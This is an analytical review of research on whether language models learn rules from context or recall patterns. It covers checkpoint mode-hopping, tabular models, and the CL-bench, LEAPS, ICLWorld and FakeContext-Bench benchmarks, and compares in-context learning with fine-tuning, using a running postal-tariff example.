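*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does the demonstrated task or continues a pattern in the answers. In one version, every demonstration has the same answer. For example, the model sees four algebra problems whose answer is 83, followed by one whose answer is 16. In the other version, the answers form a sequence. After 32 arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, the model is given 68 − 62. Continuing the pattern would give 33, but the correct answer is 6. In both versions,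 the researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer or the one that fits the pattern.

They ran these tests on checkpoints, copies of the models' weights saved at many points during training. On the sums, OLMo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call these sudden switches "mode-hopping", and found them in a second family of models too. The smaller OLMo3-7B followed the pattern more consistently, staying near 0% throughout training when it had to count letters after demonstrations with identical answers.

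Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed steady, so the switches are not general instability. The switches also appeared when the researchers measured the difference between the two answers' probabilities instead of counting correct answers. One more training step changed almost nothing, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the switching without stopping it. A checkpoint's score on one dataset was usually a poor guide to its score on another, which means the whole model does not flip between two modes. Wen and colleagues think that different circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data affects which one dominates. In a small trial, they steered the model towards the pattern or the task by choosing its training data.

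They suggest that induction heads, or similar heads that continue sequences, produce the pattern answers, and that function-vector heads do the task. But their evidence is behavioural, and they didn't measure whether the influence of those heads changed when the answers switched.

A pattern answer doesn't always indicate verbatim recall either. The answer 83 could be a copy, but 33 appears nowhere among the demonstrated answers. A model that gives it has extracted the rule "add one to the last answer" and applied it to a new case. The demonstrations fit that rule as well as they fit arithmetic, so the data again don't determine which rule is right. The test shows which one a model follows when both fit. A test of the postal tariff should therefore shuffle the list so that the fees don't form a sequence of their own.

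### Finding an exact copy and predicting a new row

Research on table-prediction models suggests that copying and doing the task can go together, although the experiments so far treat them as alternatives. These models are transformers that receive rows of a table with their labels, such as patients and their diagnoses, and predict the labels of further rows without changing their weights. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained 88 of them from scratch, each on a single table. Some transferred surprisingly well to unrelated data. For example, a model trained only on images of handwritten digits, laid out as a table, predicted Californian house prices well.

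The researchers gave each model two tests on a standard collection of classification datasets. In the first, the rows to be labelled were new. In the second, they were exact copies of labelled rows in the context, so the model only had to find the match and return its label. Both tests were scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking of the possible labels. Across the 88 models, the two scores correlated at 0.89.

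The models that were best at finding copies were also best on new rows, which suggests that retrieval is not merely a substitute for generalisation. Shaheen and colleagues argue that these models generalise by retrieving the relevant rows in the context and combining their labels, much as a nearest-neighbour program does. In training, the models learn to judge which rows are relevant, and that skill carries over to tables that were not in the training data. Lampinen and colleagues make a related point about the simplest memory task. A model trained to store and repeat vectors can also do so with new vectors, so even copying can be a general skill.

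In the experiment on Gemma, a language model, accuracy fell from 86% to 13% on ABA and from 89% to 29% on ABB when the researchers supplied the function vector but disabled nine heads that read out the answer. The missing item always appears earlier in the sequence, so a model that has the rule must still retrieve the right item from the prompt.

However, the correlation doesn't establish how the table models work. Some of them may have had better training. Shaheen and colleagues found that models trained on tens of thousands of different prediction tasks did far better on new rows than models trained on five, and such training could improve both skills separately. The copy test also doesn't isolate copying. A model that had learned a rule from the labelled rows would also get most of the copies right, just as the rule learner gives the correct fee for a repeated Oslo parcel.

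A tester could distinguish these explanations by including a wrong entry. Suppose a long postal list follows the tariff except that it gives 20 for the 4 kg parcel to Oslo. If the tester asks what the tariff implies for that parcel, a copier would answer 20 and a rule learner would answer 14. But a rule learner might treat Oslo as an exception and also answer 20, so the tester should also ask about a 4 kg parcel to Utrecht, for which a nearest-case learner would still answer 20.

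Shaheen and colleagues went beyond the correlation by forcing the models' attention to use a symmetrical measure of similarity, which makes each layer work more like a nearest-neighbour program. This raised the average AUC by 0.109 on three training tables that had produced poor models and lowered it by 0.003 on three that had produced good ones. With a large collection of training tables, it made almost no difference. These models therefore don't need a more elaborate form of comparison to do well. But they compare vectors that earlier layers have already transformed, and those layers could do a good deal of abstraction. The researchers say they can't rule out other mechanisms, and they treat language models as a separate case.

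### What internal evidence can settle

Experiments on a model's internals can distinguish between explanations that predict the same answers. Llama-2-7b copied English words correctly with either kind of copying head disabled, so we couldn't have learned from its answers alone that it had two ways of copying them. Disabling a part of the model also tests whether the model needs that part, which a correlation can't do.

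If disabling part of a model has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because another part may take over. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* warns that the effect of disabling several heads is not the sum of their separate effects, and that a mechanism that uses two heads may work reasonably well with one. So although disabling induction heads did no harm in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, those heads may still contribute.

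Finding a rule inside a model doesn't prove that the rule controls its answers. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had to follow rules stated in the prompt. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal vectors whether a passage was serving as a rule. When the models had followed a rule about format, removing the attention contribution from the rule's text cut their success from 100% to between 2% and 5%. But when they had failed to follow a rule, amplifying that contribution by a factor of up to 16 never made them choose the right token.

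An internal test of abstraction should therefore use a new rule and check that the model's representation of that rule affects its answers. For the postal tariff, a researcher could extract a function vector from many prompts that charge 3 per kilogram and add it to a prompt that charges 4 per kilogram. If the model's price for a 9 kg parcel to Accra then fell from 38 to 29, and its prices for other parcels changed to match, the vector would be carrying the rate in a form the model uses.

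## Tests built on rules and patterns absent from training

A tester can rule out prior knowledge, such as the capital of Egypt, by using material that no training text contains. The answer then has to come from the context.

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained such material in three ways for CL-bench, a large benchmark of what they call context learning. Their experts invented some of it, such as the laws and court cases of a fictional country. They created some by altering real information, for example by changing a historical event or a scientific definition. They also chose obscure or very recent material, such as the manual for a new product.

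Invented facts are the most certain to be new, although a fictional legal system still has courts and precedents, and a model will have learned how those work in training. With altered material, a wrong answer that matches the real world shows that the model relied on its training, but it may have done so because it treated the altered version as an error, not because it couldn't use it. Obscure material is the least certain to be new. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, and a manual that was new in January may be in the next model's training data by the summer. Benchmarks can also end up in training data once they are published.

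### Ciphers and grammar books

An easy way to alter known material is to encipher it. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a substitution cipher to replace some of the words in ordinary classification tasks. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. In a decodable version, "lamp" replaces "superb" every time, so a model could learn from the demonstrations what "lamp" stands for. In an undecodable version, a different random word replaces "superb" each time. Both versions damage the text about equally, so prior knowledge of film reviews should help equally with both. Better performance on the decodable version is therefore a sign of learning from the context. Fang and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage on the decodable versions across four datasets and six models.

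However, a model can benefit without breaking the code. If "lamp" appears mostly in positive reviews, a model that compares examples can label a new review containing "lamp" as positive without connecting the word to "superb". A stricter test would require the model to translate an encoded sentence back into plain English.

Languages with very few speakers provide obscure material on a larger scale. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models translated better with the book in context. But the book contains both explanations of the rules and translated example sentences, and either could have helped.

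In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the book's grammatical explanations separately from its translated example sentences. Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the sentences, so these models, which are now old, made little use of the rules the book stated. The gains from the sentences don't show that the models had worked out the grammar, because a translator can get many words right by matching fragments of a new sentence to fragments of the examples.

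### CL-bench

CL-bench has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each of which took experts about 20 hours to write. The average input is 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, which another model (GPT-5.1) checks. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement.

In one task, the context is the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the alternative it proposed left out the documented request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

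These are the results for February 2026, with averages calculated from the published scores of ten models:

| What the context provides | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| A system of rules | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| A procedure | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Data or a simulated environment | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% | 11.7% |

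GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, 23.7%. There is no human score to compare it with. Dou and colleagues explain that the experts who wrote the contexts would be biased subjects, and that other people might lack the background to understand the contexts.

As a control, GPT-5.1 attempted 1,000 randomly chosen tasks again without their contexts and solved 0.9%. Almost all of its successes on the full benchmark therefore depended on the context.

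Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, the control can't show how much of the material was new. Many of the requirements concern the form of the answer, and a model that knew every relevant fact would still fail if removing the context also removed the instructions about form. The share of individual requirements that the model met without the context would be more informative. Some answers may also only require copying from the context, so needing the context doesn't show that the model learned from it.

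### How much of it is induction

Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page describes the benchmark as measuring learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. That is fair with regard to recall from training, but it doesn't settle whether models have to abstract anything from the context. Dou and colleagues say that three of their four categories require deduction, in which the model applies knowledge, rules or procedures stated in the context. This is like giving a model a postage formula and asking for the price of a parcel. Only the last category, with about a tenth of the tasks, is supposed to require induction, in which the model discovers a law from data.

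Models did worse in that category, and Dou and colleagues conclude that induction is harder for them. But its inputs are also the longest, and all the models did worse as inputs got longer. Most solved 25% to 35% of tasks with inputs under 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% of those with inputs over 32,000. Scores also varied within the category. GPT-5.1 scored 31.1% on tasks with experimental data, well above its overall average. Its category score was low because it did worse on tasks with observational data (16.8%) and simulated environments.

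The published examples raise more doubts about what the category measures. One gives the position of an electron at a series of times, says that it is moving in a spiral through a magnetic field, and asks at what angle it entered. The grading requirements describe the expected solution. The model takes the first row after the start, divides the distances by the time to get speeds of 4.54 million metres per second across the field and 8.91 million along it, and calculates

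θ = arctan(4.54 ÷ 8.91) = 27.0°

The model can do this task with one row of data and some school physics it had already learned, without discovering a law. GPT-5.2 got 27.0° but still failed because it didn't state the units of the position data or explain why it assumed the field pointed along one axis.

Another example in the same category gives the model Ontario's regulation on lifts and asks which corporation the document repeatedly mentions. GPT-5.1 named the right one but failed, partly because it left out direct quotations. So this category contains at least one plain lookup question, and a model can score low in it by not following instructions.

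*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the requirements of the whole benchmark into content items, which concern what an answer says, and specification items, which concern its required form or the procedure it must follow. For example, if a model has to log anomalies in a stream of numbered events, noticing that a number is missing is content, while writing the exact warning label that the context prescribes for a missing number is specification. Two classifiers, one of them GPT-5.1, both labelled 55.4% of the items as specification and 22.6% as content, and differed on the rest.

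They then traced where a model could have learned each specification item:

| Source of the specification | Share of specification items |
|---|---|
| Explicit statement in the task or context | 71.6% |
| Validation pattern | 21.1% |
| Implied by an example | 2.0% |
| Convention or repeated structure | 0.8% |
| Excerpt too short to judge | 4.1% |
| Not derivable from the context | 0.4% |

Explicit rules make up 71.6% of the specification items, which are 55.4% of all the benchmark's requirements. So about 40% of the requirements are rules that the model only has to find and obey. Specifications that a model would have to infer from examples or repeated conventions make up 2.8% of the specification items, or 1.6% of all requirements. Validation patterns may also need some inference. These figures don't give a total for induction, because a law discovered from data would more often appear among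 the content items, which the table doesn't cover. But they do show that most of the specification items don't test induction.

The benchmark still tests more than verbatim recall, because models must apply a stated rule to a new case, and the drone example shows that strong models could get this wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that most failures were narrow. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and about three-quarters of those missed requirements were specifications. Allowing one miss per task would raise its score to about 37%.

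Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for searching the context, reflecting on answers or checking them, and none beat the plain prompt by more than a percentage point. A more successful method had the model list the task's specifications, write an answer, check it against the list and repair it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, while shuffling the lists between tasks lowered it. The lists covered 94.4% of the specification items in the hidden grading requirements, so the model could evidently find most of the rules when asked to, but often didn't apply them unprompted.

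In October 2026, *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) still gave 28.1% as the best reported result on CL-bench. That figure is a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform, because GPT-5.1 is far behind them. The paper does test newer models, including Grok 4.7, but on CL-bench Life, a separate set of 405 tasks drawn from everyday situations.

Training can also change how well a model does on new material. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on 4,179 worked answers about 705 newly generated contexts, none of them from CL-bench. The reasoning in each answer extracts the relevant rules from the context, then applies them. The models' scores on CL-bench rose. They couldn't have learned the benchmark's facts this way, so they probably learned better habits for working with unfamiliar documents. A test with new facts may therefore still use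 a kind of task the model has seen in training.

### Predicting from a long history

A test of induction should leave the pattern unstated and give the model enough observations to find it. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, do this in half of their benchmark. They distinguish three ways of using a long context, which the post office can illustrate:

- Recall means finding a fact that is in the context, such as the fee for a listed parcel.
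- State tracking means computing the result of a series of changes, such as how much money is in the till after 500 payments and refunds.
- Pattern learning means predicting a new outcome from many observations, such as the fee for a parcel that isn't on the list.

Formally, the context contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), with each y drawn from a hidden distribution p(y | x), and the model has to predict y for a new x. Unlike the tariff, the distribution may not fully determine y from x, in which case even a perfect learner will sometimes be wrong.

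LEAPS has six datasets for state tracking and six for pattern learning, and the researchers compare results on these datasets with results on existing recall tests. The pattern-learning tasks are to predict moves in chess and rock-paper-scissors, rank papers as a particular reviewer would, forecast world events, and predict market movements from numerical data or social media posts.

The chess task uses games that top players on the website Lichess played between January and May 2026. The model reads a long run of one player's games, with every move and the time left on the clock, and then an unfinished game by the same player. It must predict the player's next move. The position comes from the twentieth turn or later, which makes a memorised opening less likely to help. The player had not reached that position before in those five months, so the model can't look up what the player did last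 time. The guessing baseline picks a random legal move, and the score is the share of moves predicted exactly. Across all models and inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the average score was 11.9%.

If the player has avoided exchanging queens in earlier games and an exchange is now the strongest move, a model that has learned the player's habits might predict a quiet retreat instead. In most positions, however, a strong player's move is just a good move, and a model that knows chess could predict it without learning anything from the earlier games. Yen and colleagues leave a comparison with a chess program to future work. Another control would swap in a different player's games and ask about the same position, much as Redington and Chater proposed training two groups on different grammars. Only the improvement from having the right player's games would count as pattern learning.

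Chess also involves state tracking, because the model sees a list of moves and has to work out where the pieces are. A wrong prediction may mean only that the model lost track of the board. Yen and colleagues found that scores on most state-tracking tasks correlated strongly with scores on pattern-learning tasks, and suggested that the two abilities may be intertwined.

### More data, worse predictions

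Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The five strongest were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These five scored near the maximum on recall, even with 512,000 tokens, but barely beat simple guessing strategies on several forecasting tasks.

Most models got worse at pattern learning as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, even though more observations should make a pattern easier to learn. At 64,000 tokens, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B still scored 97.9% on recall, but its pattern learning had dropped from above the guessing baseline to slightly below it. Because the model could still find individual facts in the context, poor access to the text is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

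The decline is less clear for the strongest models. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average score across all models and lengths. The last two columns show each score minus the guessing baseline's score at the same length.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Lead over guessing, 8,000 | Lead over guessing, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
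| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.17 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Guessing | 0.13 | −0.04 | – | – |

Guessing also scores lower on longer inputs, which suggests that the tasks themselves get harder. In the ranking task, longer inputs contain more papers to rank as well as more examples. In the forecasting task, they contain more news articles for each question. Once the guessing baseline is subtracted, three of the five models still decline, but Terra improves and Opus 4.8 improves slightly.

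Differences this small may be due to chance. To save money, Yen and colleagues gave these five models only 50 test items per dataset, compared with 300 for the others. The market tasks have five possible answers, so guessing scores 20% on average. With 50 items, 19 out of 20 guessers would score between about 9% and 31%, so a model would need to score above that range to be clearly better than guessing. With 300 items, the range narrows to about 15% to 25%.

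Output limits matter too. Models that reason before answering had about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, and the strongest models ran at medium effort. Some Qwen models often used up their allowance before giving an answer. Yen and colleagues varied the allowance from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and found that scores stopped improving after 16,000, so a somewhat larger allowance wouldn't have changed much for the models they tried. At 128,000 tokens, the input and output together exceed what some older models can process. Qwen3-8B scored zero at that length even on recall, so its score there isn't evidence about learning.

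Other failures do concern learning. On a market task, the open model GPT-OSS-120B identified that in two examples the answer equalled the last number in the data. It adopted this as the rule without checking it against the remaining examples, and got the new case wrong. The model had abstracted a rule from too little evidence, rather than recalling an answer verbatim or comparing similar cases.

The market tasks are nevertheless a poor measure of whether models can learn patterns, because nobody knows how predictable the answers are. Average accuracy across all models was about 23% on both tasks, compared with 20% for guessing. If the data contain almost no usable pattern, a perfect learner might not do much better.

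Rock-paper-scissors avoids this problem. The researchers simulate the players, so they know the exact probability of each move. Some players tend to repeat a winning move, for example, while others try to beat whatever their opponent has played most often. The model reads the history of games and estimates the probabilities for each player's next move. Its score is one minus the Hellinger distance, which measures how far the estimate q is from the true probabilities p:

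score = 1 − √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

If a player chooses rock with probability 0.8 and paper and scissors with probability 0.1 each, a model that predicts one-third for every move scores 0.66. A model that predicts the correct probabilities scores 1 whichever move the player then makes, so bad luck in a single game can't lower the score of a model that has learned the player's strategy.

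## Moving a learned rule to new cases and new settings

Invented material stops a model from answering from its training, but a test can still repeat the situation in which the model first saw the rule. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the situation in steps and measured how much of a model's success remained. The benchmark has 160 tasks for AI agents, which are models that operate software or machines. In 110 tasks the agent uses web applications or a desktop computer, and in the other 50 it controls a simulated two-armed robot.

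Each task has one goal and three conflicting rules for reaching it. In one task, the agent must rewrite notifications to three customers. The first rule puts the opening letter in lower case and the rest in capitals, the second capitalises only the opening letter, and the third capitalises the first letter of every word. The agent receives one of the rules, either as a written description or as a video of a person following it without stating it. An agent that acts on habit can satisfy at most one of the three. In a control with no rule, the three models tested succeeded on 3% to 8% of computer tasks and on no robot tasks.

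The written and filmed rules test different abilities. A written rule only has to be applied, while an agent that watches the video has to work the rule out. The benchmark then varies the situation:

- Replay restores the situation in the demonstration.
- Resample keeps the application but draws a new instance of the task, such as a different set of song titles.
- Relocate moves the goal and the rule to another application with its own layout and style. For the robot, it changes the arm, the table and physical properties such as friction.

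### From the demonstrated situation to a new one

Thirteen computer tasks allow a direct comparison of replay and resample. Across six models, success after a video fell by 29.5 percentage points when the instance changed. These are the averages for the two strongest agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and for the other four:

| Agents | Rule | Replay | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strongest | video | 100% | 88.5% |
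| Two strongest | text | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| Four weaker | video | 84.6% | 46.2% |
| Four weaker | text | 57.7% | 53.8% |

The text scores show that the new instances were not much harder in themselves. The weaker agents scored 27 points higher with a video than with the written rule on replay, but 8 points lower on new instances. The video evidently helped them mainly by giving them actions to repeat.

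Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and one task changes a single model's score by 7.7 points. Liu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 44 points for the overall fall, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The strongest agents' fall of 11.5 points amounts to three runs out of 26. All thirteen tasks are also easy. The videos for harder computer tasks show only the part of the work that involves the rule, so agents have no complete demonstration to replay.

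Moving a rule to a different application made less difference. On 37 computer tasks, the two strongest agents averaged 77% with videos both before and after the move, and went from 73% to 70% with written rules. The weaker agents improved, from about 20% to 32% with videos. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the new applications are easier to navigate. If so, agents could be applying the rule less well after the move even if their scores stay the same. Running the same tasks in the old and new applications without any special rule would show how much easier the new ones are.

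The robot results are harder to interpret. Every robot run already requires some transfer, because the agent watches a person's hands and then acts in a simulation. When a simulated video replaced the real one, each model solved at most one more task out of 17. With videos, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 5 of 14 tasks on replay and 2 of 17 after relocation, but the sets of tasks differ, and the new arm and table make the movements themselves harder.

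An agent can succeed on replay by copying, so success there shows only that it used the demonstration. Under resampling, the agent can't succeed by repeating the recorded actions. For a formatting rule, it also can't copy a stored answer, because it has to write a title that was not in the video. But the new instances come from the same distribution as the old ones, so they are more like the 4 kg parcel to Utrecht than the 9 kg parcel to Accra, which was heavier than anything on the list. Success under relocation shows that the agent doesn't depend on where the buttons are. Relocation changes the setting but not the learned skill, so it tests only one of several dimensions of transfer.

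### One rule or three

The main results all use the third version of each rule. With videos of that version, GPT-6 Astra solved 75.7% of the 37 computer tasks, but it solved only 37.8% of them under all three versions. This suggests that half of its apparent successes were unreliable.

That overstates the effect of requiring consistency. Astra solved 48.6% of the tasks under each of the other two versions, and no agent can solve more tasks under all three than under the hardest one. So 27 of the 38 lost points reflect how much easier the third version was for Astra, and only 11 come from requiring success under all three. If its successes under the three versions had been independent, it would have solved about 18% of the tasks under all of them (0.486 × 0.486 × 0.757). It did much better than that, so its failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

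The versions differ partly because some rules are closer to what a model would do anyway. When labelling programming problems by difficulty, agents followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. No version was easiest for every model, though, and the third was hardest for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. In a benchmark with one rule per task, the choice of rule alone can therefore change the gap between two models.

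### Naming a rule and carrying it out

Before an agent acted, Liu and colleagues asked it a multiple-choice question about the rule, in a separate branch of the conversation so that the answer couldn't influence the run. These are the results with videos, pooled over the three versions:

| Agent and domain | Identified the rule | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, computer | 97.3% | 57.7% |
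| GPT-6 Astra, robot | 98.0% | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, robot | 100% | 5.9% |

Picking a rule from a list is easier than stating it unprompted, so the first column may overstate how well the agents learned the rules. At least for the robot, the second column may understate it. In one run, Astra knew the order in which four coloured blocks had to go into a box and started with the right one, but the block didn't settle into its cell. Astra tried to grip it again several times and gave up. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. Failures like this result from poor dexterity and provide almost no evidence on whether the model abstracted the rule.

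The computer tasks are more informative, but in many of them the rule applies to only one step of a long task that can fail at other steps. For medium and hard tasks, Liu and colleagues give partial credit if the agent got the step with the rule right. Only 27% of Astra's failed computer runs in the main experiment earned any partial credit. In the rest, the agent may have applied the rule wrongly or never reached that step. Running a short task with the same rule alongside the long one would help distinguish these cases, which the score can't do.

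### Knowing where a rule stops

In ICLWorld, following an odd rule is always correct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with ICLWorld's, tested the opposite case in *When Context Misleads*. Their FakeContext-Bench contains 3,500 questions built on 700 false theories in seven subjects, from physics to history. About two-sevenths of the theories are pseudoscience from the internet, and the researchers invented the rest.

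In one example, the user has developed a personal theory of mechanics in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. Three worked examples apply the theory. The question then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 4 × 18 ÷ 3 = 24 newtons, but physics gives 4 × (18 − 12) ÷ 3 = 8 newtons, which counts as the correct answer.

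The main measure is the Reality Rate, the share of correct answers among those that match either the facts or the false theory:

Reality Rate = N(reality) ÷ [N(reality) + N(context)]

| Model | Factual answer | False theory's answer | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
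| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 13.6% |

Neither of ICLWorld's two strongest agents is in this table, so it doesn't show whether they make the same mistake.

A model that answers 24 has learned the rule and can calculate with it. Its overextension can still reasonably be counted as a failure of skill, because knowing a rule includes knowing which cases it covers. A clerk who used the parcel tariff for ferry tickets would misprice them even if the arithmetic were correct. This matters a good deal for an agent with a long memory, since most of the lessons in its notes will be irrelevant to its current task.

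It is less clear whether this question shows overextension. The user defines the theory's "motion force" as an object's actual average net force, and the question uses the same phrase, so a model could fairly assume that the user wants an answer according to the theory. The theory's formula is also in the prompt, so an answer of 24 doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the examples. It would be better to ask each question twice, once about the theory and once about standard physics. A model that understands both well would answer 24 and then 8.

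The worked examples themselves have a strong effect. In the base versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, removing the examples raised the Reality Rate by an average of 30 points, while removing the accompanying statement raised it by 7.5. Larger models in the family were better at ordinary in-context learning and slightly worse at resisting the false theories. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on a standard test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%.

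Training can improve one of the two abilities at the expense of the other, or improve both. Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so that a model has to rely on its demonstrations. It raised the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's in-context learning score from 69.7% to 74.9%, but cut its Reality Rate from 27.5% to 9.8%. Li and colleagues then trained the same model on a mixture of cases in which the demonstrated rule did and didn't apply. This raised both scores, to 76.0% and 34.0%. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that models trained with demonstrations that resembled the target became more likely to copy labels from the context and less accurate on cases without close neighbours. Mixing similar and dissimilar demonstrations corrected this.

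### The same facts in the context or in the weights

If a model can use material flexibly while it is in the context, it might use it just as flexibly after training on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two. They put a set of invented facts into the context of Gemini 1.5 Flash, or used the same facts for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. (For the largest datasets, only an eighth of the documents went into the context.)

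The simplest test reverses a statement. A model reads that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed a film, and is later given the description of the director and must choose the matching name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its context. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, well below chance, because it chose other names that had appeared at the ends of sentences in its training data.

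The syllogism test requires the model to combine two statements. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because word associations lead to the right answer for some forms of syllogism, but in-context learning did much better. In-context learning also did better on a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. However, it barely helped with categories for which the material contained only one fact.

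These results are good evidence of flexible use, but only weak evidence of abstraction. A model can reverse a statement that is still in the context just by searching for it from the other end, as someone with the postal list can find which 4 kg parcel cost 14 without knowing the tariff. A syllogism takes more than a search, but the model can apply logic it learned in training to the two new sentences, without having to discover a rule from many cases.

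A smaller experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closer to testing rule learning. They invented "derivatoids", a procedure that transforms mathematical expressions in a way that resembles taking a derivative. For example, it turns a term cxᵉ into (c + e)xᵉ⁺² and replaces "sin" with "meep". The model saw the procedure applied to some combinations of expressions and had to apply it to others. With few examples, in-context learning generally beat fine-tuning, and performance on the new combinations was about as good as on familiar ones. However, the score measured overlap with the correct output, so a partly correct answer could still score well.

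Even in this study, in-context learning did not always do better than fine-tuning. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of the model did better after fine-tuning than with the facts in its context. Fine-tuning also matched and sometimes beat in-context learning when the researchers first had a model write out inferences from the facts and added those to the training data. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes another remedy, training fine-tuned models to reason before they answer. This helped with several kinds of inference, but having the facts in the context still worked best on strict reversals.

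Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights. They used strings from an invented grammar, much like the ones psychologists use with people. A model passed if it gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than copies with one edit that broke the grammar. Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on this test, and with enough examples every model came close to a perfect score.

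The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lampinen and colleagues mostly measured what a model can infer from statements in its context, while Ghosh and colleagues measured how well it extracts a pattern from many examples. Lampinen and colleagues would also expect small models without instruction training to be poor at in-context learning.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on languages that differed from the original by one to five grammar rules. Both methods did equally well, and neither succeeded beyond the nearest language. A learner that had mastered the original grammar would have no reason to prefer strings that break it, though they describe the result as a limit on generalisation. Similarly, someone who knows that a post office charges 3 per kilogram shouldn't calculate postage at 4 without any sign that the rate has changed, and doing so would be a mistake by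 the standard of FakeContext-Bench.

Both studies found that unfamiliar symbols make in-context learning worse. Gemini did considerably worse on reversals when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names, and in the grammar experiment in-context learning was worst with tokens the model had rarely seen in training. A model that fails a test with nonsense words may therefore have had trouble with the words rather than the rule.

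### Hiding the names of the variables

Prior knowledge can also be measured instead of excluded. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, gave models rows of real data and asked them to predict a number, such as the price of a used car from its mileage and fuel economy. Four versions of the prompt separate what the model knew from what it learned:

| Prompt | What the model sees | What it can use |
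|---|---|---|
| Named | real names and real prices | prior knowledge and examples |
| Anonymised | "Feature 1", "Output" and real prices | examples |
| Randomised | real names and random prices | prior knowledge, with misleading examples |
| No examples | real names, with the average price and its spread | prior knowledge |

The three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, are now old. With 10 examples, they predicted better when the prompt used the real names, but with 100 they did about equally well with named and anonymised prompts. Their predictions were worst when the prices in the examples were random, and got worse with more examples, so the models were clearly using those prices.

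Nafar and colleagues express the value of the names as the percentage by which they reduce the error:

KER = (error without names − error with names) ÷ error without names × 100

Suppose the correct fee for a parcel is 29, and a model predicts 23 when the columns are anonymous and 27 when they are named "weight" and "city". Naming the columns reduces the error from 6 to 2, or by 67%.

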